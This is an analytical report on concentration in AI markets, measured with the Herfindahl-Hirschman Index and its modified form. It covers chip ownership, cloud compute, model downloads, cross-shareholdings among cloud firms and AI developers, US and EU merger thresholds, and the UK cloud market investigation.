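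The HHI began at around 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries in 2021, when American companies dominated. The paper lists these two levels in the reverse order, but a US share above 60% puts the country index above 3,600. Both indices fell as volunteers and small groups began adapting image generators, and started to rise again in 2025 with the success of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

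For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the HHI of download shares by developer is roughly 460 to 570. The ten leading developers contribute about 460 points, and the rest can add at most about 100.

The largest share, 16.4%, belongs to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. Crediting its downloads to the original developers would change the HHI. In the extreme case where they all went to DeepSeek, which already has 9.6%, the HHI would rise by 315 points. Longpre and colleagues use both methods of attribution and consider both valid.

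An index by country is even more sensitive to how the market is defined. Individuals with no listed affiliation account for 33.8% of downloads, international or online groups for 23.8%, China for 17.1% and the United States for 15.8%. Counting the first two categories as countries gives an HHI of about 2,280. Leaving their squared shares out of the sum but keeping their downloads in the total gives 570, and removing their downloads from the total as well gives about 3,160.

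Downloads are also a weak measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a hobbyist may download it and never open it. Download data omits closed models, which developers offer only as a service. Longpre and colleagues cite research that puts closed models' share of revenue at 95%. They recommend their data for broad trends, not for precise measures of concentration.

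### Which boundary fits which question

The table gives the main results. Ranges reflect holders that the source does not identify.

| Market and holder | Unit | Source | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, by company that owns them | H100e | Epoch AI | About 1,240 |
| The same, with five US hyperscalers as one | H100e | Epoch AI | At least 5,040 |
| The same, by owner's country | H100e | Epoch AI | 6,240–9,050 |
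| The same, by designer | H100e | Epoch AI | 4,550–4,840 |
| Late 2025 shipments without Google's and Amazon's chips, by designer | H100e | Voronoi | About 8,020 |
| Rentable AI compute outside China, by company | H100e | Epoch AI | 1,440–2,470 |
| All cloud infrastructure, by company | Revenue | *Artificial Intelligence* | 1,410 |
| Frontier models in 2025, by developer | Models | *Artificial Intelligence* | About 490 |
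| Frontier models in early 2026, by country | Models | *Artificial Intelligence* | 5,539 (provisional) |
| Activity on OpenRouter, by provider | Usage | *Artificial Intelligence* | 1,149 |
| Advanced packaging, by company | Market share | *Artificial Intelligence* | 8,100 |
| Recent open-weight models, by developer | Downloads | Longpre and colleagues | 460–570 |

For the economic question, the market should include the suppliers a buyer could choose from. For a developer that rents its chips, the relevant measure is each company's share of rentable compute. For a cloud company that buys chips, it is each designer's share among those that sell to outsiders, where the HHI is several times higher. Neither buyer can learn much about prices from the number of models each developer releases.

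For the political question, the market boundary should depend on who can give orders. A government worried about foreign dependence should group chips by the owner's country, and also by the designer's country, because the United States can restrict what all its companies sell abroad, as its export controls on China have shown. A government worried about its own technology companies should count each company separately and combine only those it has reason to think would act together. Politics has no equivalent of the 5% price test for deciding when five companies count as one, so choosing between HHIs of 1,240 and 5,040 requires evidence about how the companies behave.

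## Partial ownership and supply contracts between the firms counted

The ordinary HHI treats two companies either as one holder or as two independent ones. Some pairs of cloud companies and AI developers fit neither description. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and competes with it through Google DeepMind. When Anthropic wins a customer from DeepMind, Google loses the sale but gains a fraction of Anthropic's profit, so it has less reason to compete for that customer than an independent rival would.

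### Current stakes

Microsoft held about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's results, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Its stake was 25% in June and about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft also announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and a deal to supply it with $30 billion of computing, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft's OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*.

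Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the company's stock-market listing, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explains that the investors' shares become ordinary shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google cannot gain votes by converting them. Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

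Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.7% stake because it also holds notes convertible into Anthropic shares at about $2 or $5 each. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at $70 to $78, and at those prices the notes are worth nearly as much as the shares they convert into. Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all the notes, and its financial interest is already close to that. Press accounts also mention a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership, without explaining how it fits with a 14.7% stake. The gains are large even for Amazon, which booked $16.8 billion before tax on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

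### The modified HHI

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop introduced the modified HHI (MHHI) in 1986 to study joint ventures between competitors. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a general framework for companies that own parts of one another. It separates two things that usually go together:

- Financial interest is the fraction of a firm's profit that an owner receives.
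- Control is the owner's ability to decide what the firm does, such as how much it produces or what it charges.

Non-voting shares give an owner financial interest without control. A special class of shares with extra votes can do the opposite.

The MHHI comes from the Cournot model, which also links the ordinary HHI to profit margins. Suppose firms A and B have shares a and b, and A's managers value a dollar of B's profit at w dollars of A's own. If A expands, the price falls and B earns less. A's managers now take account of part of that loss, so they produce less and A's margin rises from a ÷ ε to

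(a + w × b) ÷ ε

where shares are fractions and ε is again the sensitivity of demand to price. If B's managers value a dollar of A's profit at v dollars of B's own, averaging the margins across the market gives the ordinary HHI plus an extra term. With shares in percent, that term is

Points added = (w + v) × a × b

For independent firms, both weights are 0 and the term disappears. For merged firms, both weights are 1 and the term is 2ab, the usual increase from a merger.

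### A 14% stake in Anthropic

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 25.8% of the five leading developers' compute and Anthropic had 19.4%. The product of the two shares is about 500. The table uses an illustrative 14% for Google's stake in Anthropic, which is close to the current figure and matches the one in court filings from early 2025, reported in Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic*.

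| Arrangement | DeepMind's weight on Anthropic's profit | Anthropic's weight on DeepMind's profit | Points added | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,219 |
| Silent stake of 14% | 0.14 | 0 | 70 | 2,289 |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 3,220 |
| Complete control with 14% of the profits | 0.14 | 7.14 | 3,645 | 5,864 |

Google's stake in Anthropic is silent, meaning that it gives Google no control. The stake slightly changes DeepMind's incentives but not Anthropic's, so it adds only 7% as many points to the index as a merger would.

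The value in the last row is higher than the value for a merger because Google would make Anthropic's decisions while bearing only 14% of the cost. If Anthropic gave up a dollar of profit, Google would lose 14 cents and the other shareholders 86 cents. Google would therefore gain by making Anthropic sacrifice up to $7.14 (1 ÷ 0.14) to earn DeepMind one more dollar. A sole owner of both companies would sacrifice no more than one dollar, because it would bear the whole loss.

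The figure of 3,645 shows the direction of the incentive but is a poor forecast. By the margin formula, Anthropic's profit margin would be 2.04 ÷ ε, and a margin cannot exceed 100% of the price. If ε were below 2.04, Google would do best to shut Anthropic down, and the shares used in the calculation would no longer apply. If Google had complete control but only 1% of the profits, the formula would add about 50,000 points, five times the highest possible HHI. In practice, Anthropic's other shareholders would probably sue long before Google's control had such effects. The model also assumes that shares of compute match shares of sales, which is only roughly true of AI developers.

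### How much control a stake gives

Most stakes that carry votes fall somewhere between silence and complete control. The general formula handles them by giving each owner of firm B some influence g over B's decisions. If an owner receives a fraction f of B's profit and a fraction h of A's, B's weight on A's profit is

v = (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + …) ÷ (g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + …)

Company filings often give f and h, but researchers have to assume g. They commonly assume that influence is proportional to the size of the stake.

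That assumption can produce strange results. Suppose Google's 14% of Anthropic carried ordinary votes and one other investor owned the remaining 86%. Anthropic's weight on DeepMind's profit would be 0.14 ÷ (0.14² + 0.86²), or 0.18, and the stake would add 162 points in total. If thousands of tiny shareholders owned the 86% instead, the squares of their stakes would sum to almost zero. The weight would then be 0.14 ÷ 0.14², or 7.14, the same as if Google had complete control. A 14% shareholder does have more influence when every other shareholder is tiny, but not nearly that much more.

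Specialists acknowledge that control is hard to measure. Slides in the New York State Bar Association's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019) state that the theory is understood but that "we do not know very well how to measure control". In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), Daniel O'Brien, who helped devise the framework, calls knowledge of how ownership translates into control "unsettled".

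### Whether common owners change what firms do

Most of the evidence concerns common ownership, in which investment funds own shares in several competing companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu started the debate with a study of American airlines, whose largest shareholders were often the same few funds. They compared each route's MHHI with its ticket prices between 2001 and 2014, and concluded that common ownership had made tickets about 3 to 7% more expensive. As a further test, they used BlackRock's 2009 takeover of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, because it changed the overlap among airlines' owners for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

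Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline evidence in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the link with prices came from the market shares inside the measure, not from ownership or control. This is a serious objection because the points added depend on market shares as well as stakes. If DeepMind's market share rose from 25.8% to 30%, the silent stake would add 81 points instead of 70, even though no stake in Anthropic had changed hands. Market shares and prices also affect each other, so the MHHI can correlate with prices even if common owners do nothing.

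Later studies have reached different conclusions. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that American breakfast cereal prices fitted a model in which firms pursue their own profits better than one in which firms also serve their shareholders' interests in rivals. Other researchers have reported harm to competition in seeds and pharmaceuticals, and higher prices across hundreds of consumer goods. Another study found that start-ups competed less when they shared venture capital investors. This case is probably the closest to AI developers, because venture capitalists tend to have large stakes in companies and direct contact with them.

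*Common Ownership, Institutional Investors, and Antitrust* describes two proposals that scholars made in response to the early findings. Under one, US authorities would investigate any share purchase that pushed both the MHHI and the increase in it above set levels. The other would limit investors' holdings in certain industries. The evidence looks too mixed, and measures of control too uncertain, to support an automatic rule based on the MHHI.

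The 70 points for Google's silent stake depend much less on this dispute. Google controls DeepMind outright and benefits directly from Anthropic's profits, so the figure doesn't require an assumption about how a distant fund influences either company's managers. It is still uncertain whether DeepMind's managers consider the stake, which Asianet Newsable puts at about 4% of the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

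### Stakes between suppliers and customers

Of these stakes, only Google's directly links two of the five developers. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the five, so their stakes add nothing under the two-firm formula. The general formula could add points for Microsoft as a common owner of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if Microsoft had influence over at least one of them. Switching to the index of chip owners would not help capture these stakes, because OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it.

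These stakes matter mainly because they make a supplier a part owner of its customer. If Amazon charges Anthropic one dollar more for computing and Anthropic's profit falls by that amount, Amazon loses about 15 cents through its stake, whereas it would keep the whole dollar from an unrelated developer. Amazon therefore has a modest reason to offer Anthropic better terms, or to serve it first when chips are scarce, at the expense of developers in which it has no stake.

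Such stakes can harm competition even without votes. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation*, a theoretical paper, finds that when retailers buy non-controlling stakes in their supplier, those stakes raise competition concerns that full control would not. The result does not carry over directly to AI, where the supplier usually owns part of the customer.

### Contracts that no stake-based formula includes

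Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has changed considerably while its stake has stayed much the same. Azure was once the only cloud on which OpenAI could run, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and the arrangement became strained as OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could supply. TechRadar's *We are pushing the frontier across our entire AI stack* reports that Microsoft has since given up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's compute provider. Being able to take its business elsewhere puts a developer in a much stronger position, but the MHHI would be the same under either contract.

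OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the percentage. This gives Microsoft an interest in OpenAI's sales beyond its 24% stake. Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion, nearly 11% of its revenue, from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, so cutting OpenAI off would be expensive.

Amazon's contract with Anthropic may give it more influence than its non-voting shares do. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Amazon has also agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion, in instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Some of Amazon's money may therefore return to it as cloud revenue. According to *Mapping the AI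 Supply Chain*, some closed loops between companies are signs of a healthy industry, but others, such as circular financing that inflates market values, may point to concentration and anti-competitive behaviour.

Cloud providers also sell the developers' models. According to NDTV Profit, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which offer competing models. A cloud provider could hurt Anthropic by promoting its own model to those customers, without restricting Anthropic's supply of chips.

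### A competitor as landlord

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which makes it dependent on a competitor without any shareholding. SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links to its other data centers.

HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then said that this notice period followed an initial 180 days and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but warned that if compute became very tight "we might need it back at some point",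 according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026).

The companies later enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an article in an independent newsletter, Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lists two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. The same newsletter's *Anthropic, Amended* points out that the SpaceX capacity could end before the data centers meant to replace it are ready.

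With Colossus 1 added to its fleet, Anthropic would have had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and SpaceX could have reclaimed a fifth of that. The MHHI doesn't capture this power because a lease is not an ownership stake. If SpaceX ended the lease, the ordinary HHI among the five developers would fall from about 2,360 back to 2,219, so the market would look less concentrated just after SpaceX had taken a fifth of a competitor's compute.

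## Where merger thresholds come from and what they test

Competition authorities use the HHI mainly to screen mergers. They calculate what the index would be after a deal and how many points the deal would add. In the United States, a merger that exceeds set thresholds for both triggers a structural presumption, so the agencies treat it as unlawful unless the companies can show that it would not harm competition.

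### The American thresholds

The Department of Justice published its first merger guidelines in 1968. They set thresholds for market shares but, according to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, did not usefully explain how the department would define a market. The 1982 guidelines added the hypothetical monopolist test for defining markets and switched to the HHI, classing a market as moderately concentrated from 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800. William Baxter, who headed the department's Antitrust Division, applied the thresholds strictly, so companies could predict fairly well which mergers he would challenge.

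The agencies raised the two HHI thresholds to 1,500 and 2,500 in 2010. In December 2023 they lowered the upper threshold back to 1,800. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) describes this as one of the most significant changes in the new guidelines.

| Guidelines | Highly concentrated above | Equal firms at that level | Rise that triggers a likely challenge or a presumption |
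|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1,800 | 5.6 | More than 100 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 4 | More than 200 |
| 2023 | 1,800 | 5.6 | More than 100 |

The 2023 guidelines also presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100, however low the index is. The 30% figure goes back to 1963, when the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Philadelphia banks that together would have had at least that share of their local market.

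The lower level matters most for markets with six or seven competitors of similar size. If two of six equal firms merge, the index rises from 1,667 to 2,222. The 2023 guidelines presume that such a merger is harmful, but the 2010 guidelines did not. ION Analytics reported a warning that the agencies might now challenge mergers of this kind, which they had rarely done outside the energy sector. Michael Kades, a Justice Department official, replied that the change was "conservative" and that recent research would arguably support even stricter thresholds.

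The 2023 guidelines are still in force. After the change of administration in 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected calls to reinstate the 2010 version, and the acting head of the Antitrust Division took the same position (Vedder Price, *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*). In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, but it would cover collaborations between competitors, not mergers (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). An FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that the agency was using the 2023 guidelines to assess AI deals (Brown, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, 2026). The guidelines do not bind the courts, which make the final decision if a company fights a challenge.

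### The European levels

The European Union uses the HHI to identify mergers that are probably harmless. Under its 2004 guidelines for mergers between competitors, the European Commission is unlikely to object, barring special circumstances, if any of these conditions holds:

- The companies' combined share is no more than 25%.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI is between 1,000 and 2,000, and the merger adds less than 250 points.
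- The HHI is above 2,000, and the merger adds less than 150 points.

The Commission's April 2026 draft to replace these guidelines keeps the first three conditions almost unchanged. According to Van Nieuwenborgh (2026), in *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU*, the fourth would cover any merger that adds less than 150 points and leaves the companies with a combined share below 50%. Van Nieuwenborgh describes the 25% condition as new, but Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* lists it among the earlier guidelines' conditions.

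The 2004 levels still applied in November 2026. The European Commission planned to finish its review in the last quarter of the year, according to its *Review Merger Guidelines* (2026). The Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) described the review as still under way on 11 November.

A merger that meets none of the European conditions is not presumed harmful. The draft text, which an Italian legal site published as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), says that EU merger law presumes neither harm nor its absence. To find a merger harmful, the Commission has to conclude from all the evidence that it is more likely than not to impede competition significantly.

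### Why concentration might raise prices

The Cournot model's link between the HHI and profit margins is the most exact reason for using the index. It follows from each company's decision about how much to sell. Let P be the market price, Q the industry's total output, qᵢ the output of company i and cᵢ its cost of producing one more unit. If the company sells one more unit, it earns P − cᵢ on that unit. But the extra output lowers the market price by a small amount d, so the company loses d on each of the qᵢ units it was already selling. It expands until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

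P − cᵢ = qᵢ × d

Dividing both sides by P gives the company's profit margin. The right-hand side can then be split into the company's share and a term that is the same for every company:

(P − cᵢ) ÷ P = (qᵢ ÷ Q) × (d × Q ÷ P) = sᵢ ÷ ε

Here sᵢ is the company's share as a fraction, and ε, the elasticity of demand, equals P ÷ (d × Q). To find the industry's average margin, weight each company's margin by its share and add them up:

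Average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) ÷ ε = HHI ÷ ε

with the HHI on its scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 1.5, an HHI of 1,800 implies an average margin of 12%, and an HHI of 2,500 implies 16.7%. The margin rises steadily with the index and does not jump at either level, so the model supports using the HHI but cannot justify any particular threshold.

The economist George Stigler gave a different reason in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Companies that agree to keep prices high can each gain by secretly undercutting the others, so the agreement lasts only if they can catch cheats. They cannot see a secret discount, but they can notice when they lose customers. Stigler argued that cheating is easier to detect this way when there are few sellers.

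If n new customers choose among the companies at random, in proportion to market shares, the number who choose a company with share s has a variance of n × s × (1 − s). These variances add up to n × (1 − HHI), with the HHI on a 0-to-1 scale. A higher HHI therefore means less random variation, which makes an unexpected loss of customers stronger evidence of cheating. But the total variance falls only from 0.90n at an HHI of 1,000 to 0.82n at 1,800 (on the usual 10,000-point scale), so this argument does not produce a sharp threshold either.

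Stigler's argument only partly fits AI compute. A few developers rent much of the capacity under huge private contracts, which makes it hard to tell a secret discount from bad luck. But stock-market filings now reveal the terms of some of those contracts. According to Van Nieuwenborgh, the EU draft also warns that algorithms and large datasets may help companies monitor one another's behaviour.

### The level or the change

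Under the 2ab formula, a merger of companies with 5% and 10% of the market adds 100 points to the index, as does a merger of companies with 50% and 1%. The calculation assumes that the merged company keeps all its customers, but in the Cournot model it would normally produce less than the two companies did separately and lose some share to rivals, unless the merger cut its costs.

Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston argued in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (2022) that authorities worried about the prices a merged company will set on its own should look only at the change in the HHI and ignore its level. The Cournot formula shows why. The price stays the same after a merger only if the merged company maximizes its profit by selling the two companies' combined output at the old price. Its margin must then be (a + b) ÷ ε, where a and b are the two companies' market shares as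 fractions and ε is the price elasticity of demand. This is higher than either company's margin before the merger, so the merged company's costs have to fall.

Suppose two companies with 10% each merge and ε is 1.5. Each had a margin of 6.7%, so its cost was 93.3% of the price. The merged company needs a margin of 13.3% and a cost of 86.7%, which means cutting costs by about 7%. This calculation doesn't use the other companies' shares, so the required saving is the same whether the rest of the market is one large company or a hundred small ones. The HHI would be very different in those two markets, but the merger would raise it by 200 points in both.

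Nocke and Whinston also argued that the thresholds then in force could let harmful mergers through. But their argument against using the level of the index does not cover collusion, which depends on the number and size of the remaining sellers. The 2023 guidelines use both the level of the index and the change in it, so they presume harm from this merger of two companies with 10% shares only if the index ends up above 1,800.

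### Why a high index may not mean market power

Many economists object to treating a concentrated market as evidence of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* summarises two versions of this objection from 2019. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against reviving a discredited older school of research that inferred market power directly from concentration, and called for detailed study of each industry. Carl Shapiro argued that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, so analysts need to find out why it rose.

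The Cournot model can produce the case Shapiro described. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and two companies each have a cost of 40 per unit. Each sells 20 units at a price of 60, and the HHI is 5,000. Then one company cuts its cost to 25 per unit. It expands to 30 units and its rival shrinks to 15. The price falls to 55, even though the HHI rises to 5,556 and the average margin rises from 33% to 45%.

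Something similar may have happened in AI compute. Google's share of the world's AI chips grew from about 20% to 25% during 2025, mainly because it built more of its own TPUs. If TPUs provide computing more cheaply, the higher index may partly reflect lower costs.

This objection is weaker against the change in HHI that a merger causes. A merger adds 2ab points because one company now owns both businesses, even if neither has improved its product. The companies can still argue that merging will cut their costs, but they have to show that it will.

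### A merger of Microsoft and Meta

At the end of 2025 Microsoft owned about 17.5% of the world's AI chips and Meta about 11.25%. If the two merged, the ownership index would rise by 2 × 17.5 × 11.25, or 394 points, from about 1,240 to about 1,630. The table compares this with three other hypothetical mergers. CoreWeave is part of the residual in the 1,240 figure, so counting it as a separate owner adds 18 points in its row.

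| Merger | Joint share | Rise | HHI after | US presumption | Meets a 2004 EU condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Meta | 28.75% | 394 | 1,633 | No | No |
| Google and CoreWeave | 29.3% | 213 | 1,470 | No | Yes |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 30% | 438 | 1,677 | Only if the share is above 30% | No |
| Google and Meta | 36.25% | 563 | 1,802 | Yes | No |

Neither US presumption would apply to a merger of Microsoft and Meta. The deal would raise the index by almost 400 points, more than the 100 that the guidelines require, but the index would stay below 1,800 and the joint share would be just under 30%. The merged company would still have to cut its average costs by about 10% to keep prices from rising, according to the Cournot formula with ε at 1.5.

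The result is close enough that errors in the estimates could change it. If Meta had more than about 2.6 million H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range, and the other owners' holdings were unchanged, the joint share would exceed 30% and the second presumption would apply. The HHI test is less sensitive to such errors. Even if the residual were as concentrated as the Oracle ceiling allows, the index after the merger would be about 1,770, still below the 1,800 threshold.

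A more serious difficulty is that the world's AI chips may not form a market in the legal sense. Microsoft rents out much of its compute, while Meta uses nearly all of its own. In a market for rented compute, Meta would have almost no share and the merger would add almost nothing to the index. The two companies do compete as buyers, however, and the 2023 guidelines also cover mergers between competing buyers. Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data center sales and Meta for about 13%. If the agencies treated purchases of these chips as a market, the joint share would be about 34% and the 30% presumption could apply. Proving harm would still be difficult because Nvidia also has plenty of bargaining power.

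The US agencies can challenge a merger without relying on either presumption. They could use internal documents to show that the merging companies compete closely, or argue that the merged company would withhold something its rivals need. For example, Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both compete with Meta's laboratory. If Microsoft merged with Meta, it would have more reason to offer them worse terms.

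In Europe, Microsoft's stake of about 24% in OpenAI could also count against the deal. According to Van Nieuwenborgh, the draft guidelines would let the Commission consider whether a merging company's minority stake in a competitor weakens competition between them. A stake below 5% would not normally be enough by itself. The draft would also let the Commission adjust concentration measures where the same investors hold stakes in several competitors.

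### Growth without a merger

Merger thresholds do not apply when a company grows by buying more chips. Google's growth in 2025 raised its contribution to the index by about 210 points, twice the rise that counts as significant in a merger, but there was no deal for the agencies to review. If its share grew from 25% to 40% in the same way, its own contribution would rise by 975 points.

Other laws cover what a large company does with its position. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation and attempts to monopolise, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains. The EU prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Under its September 2026 guidelines, dominance is "generally unlikely" when a company has less than 40% of the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* (2026). Google's 25% of AI chips would be well below that level. Under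 both laws, an authority has to prove misconduct, since growing large by selling a better product is legal.

Some deals fall between growth and a conventional merger. The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that AI companies are trying licensing agreements, alliances and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. These deals can still attract an investigation, but the 2ab formula is hard to apply when no company has acquired another's market share.

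### An index of the inference market

Using an outdated threshold can change how a figure is interpreted. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates an HHI for companies that sell inference by the token. The third column shows the paper's own classifications.

| Quarter | HHI | Du's classification | By the 2023 US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
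| Early 2024 | 3,215 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

Du's March 2026 paper uses the 2010 thresholds, which the agencies had replaced more than two years earlier. Du estimates that DeepSeek has 13% of this market. If it merged with a company that had 5%, the index would rise by 130 points to 2,216, which is enough for a presumption of harm under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones.

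The market shares used to calculate the index are also uncertain. Du collected the prices of 318 models from OpenRouter, 62 historical prices, and Epoch AI's records of models and their training. Du acknowledges that these data do not include transaction volumes and that the market shares are estimated from a proxy, but does not say what the proxy is.

OpenAI's estimated 34% share contributes 1,156 of the latest 2,086 points. If its real share were 29%, the index would be about 1,920, and if it were 39%, about 2,320, with the other companies' shares adjusted in proportion. Using a different data source can change the result more. *Artificial Intelligence* measures activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and reports an HHI of 1,149, far below the 1,800 level, although both papers set out to measure how customers divide their use among models.

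Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. The long fall in the index somewhat supports this view, if the proxy is consistent over time. It is harder to tell whether falling concentration made inference cheaper. The lowest prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2025, but Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design. That estimate is a residual, the part of the fall that hardware and other measured inputs do not explain, so it may include some effect of competition. Separating the effect of competition from that of better software and design would require data on each company's costs, which Du does not have.

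## What competition authorities have found about foundation models and AI clouds

Researchers such as Du have to estimate market shares from public evidence, but a competition authority can order companies to hand over revenue figures and customer records. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did this for cloud computing between October 2023 and July 2025. It calculated an HHI but decided not to rely on it much. Authorities have also studied foundation models, which are large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. These studies mostly looked at who controls the inputs.

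### The UK cloud investigation

*UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the case began with a study by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which concluded that some features of the sector were holding back competition. Ofcom then asked the CMA to investigate.

The CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services provisional decision report* (2025) separates infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networking, from platform as a service (PaaS), which is a set of tools for building and running applications on that infrastructure. The CMA defined the geographic market for both as the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA). Customers use data centers abroad, so a UK-only market would be too narrow. But some need local data centers for legal or security reasons, and nearby ones respond faster. Customers also universally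 rejected the Chinese company Alibaba as an alternative, in some cases because of concerns about security or control over data.

The CMA publishes market shares as ranges to keep the companies' figures confidential. The table gives the 2023 shares from the provisional report and the 2024 shares from the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025).

| Measure | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
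|---|---|---|---|
| UK IaaS revenue, 2023 | 40–50% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| UK PaaS revenue, 2023 | 20–30% | 20–30% | 5–10% |
| Growth in UK IaaS revenue, 2023 | 40–50% | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Data center capacity in the UK and EEA, 2023 | 30–40% | 40–50% | 10–20% |
| Data center capacity worldwide, 2023 | 40–50% | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| IaaS, final decision, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| PaaS, final decision, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

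Amazon led by UK revenue in 2023, but Microsoft had led by European capacity since 2021. The capacity shares are slightly too high because the total includes only the companies that gave data to the CMA. Amazon calculated a much lower share for itself by dividing its capacity by research firms' estimates of the total. It said this share was below a figure that the CMA gives only as between 10% and 20%. The CMA preferred the providers' own data, but the choice of total can change a share a lot, even when everyone agrees on Amazon's capacity.

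The CMA also changed its estimate of Amazon's share of PaaS. In January 2025 it named Amazon as the largest provider, with a share of 20–30% in every year from 2020 to 2023. In July it put Amazon's share at 10–20% since 2020, behind Microsoft. Both estimates cover 2020 to 2023, so the CMA must have revised its data or its method. One possible reason is that some services fall on the border between IaaS and PaaS, and the CMA had to decide how to classify them.

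### An HHI that counts "Other" as one company

The CMA's guidance for market investigations treats a market with an HHI above 1,000 as concentrated and one above 2,000 as highly concentrated. For each year from 2020 to 2023, the CMA calculated an HHI of more than 3,000 for IaaS, more than 1,900 for PaaS and more than 2,000 for the two combined. The IaaS figure is over twice the 1,410 that *Artificial Intelligence* gives for all cloud infrastructure worldwide, which is a much broader market.

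All three figures are too high because the calculation treats a group of firms labelled "Other" as a single company, as the CMA's *Appendix D* explains. The CMA says the problem is worse for PaaS but does not publish a corrected figure. The same mistake in a spreadsheet would raise the HHI for AI chip ownership from about 1,240 to 2,066.

The published ranges allow a rough correction. In IaaS, the smaller providers together had 5–10% of revenue in 2023, so counting them as one company added at most 100 points to the index. In earlier years they had 10–20%, which added at most 400 points. The corrected index is therefore above 2,600 in every year, and IaaS is still highly concentrated.

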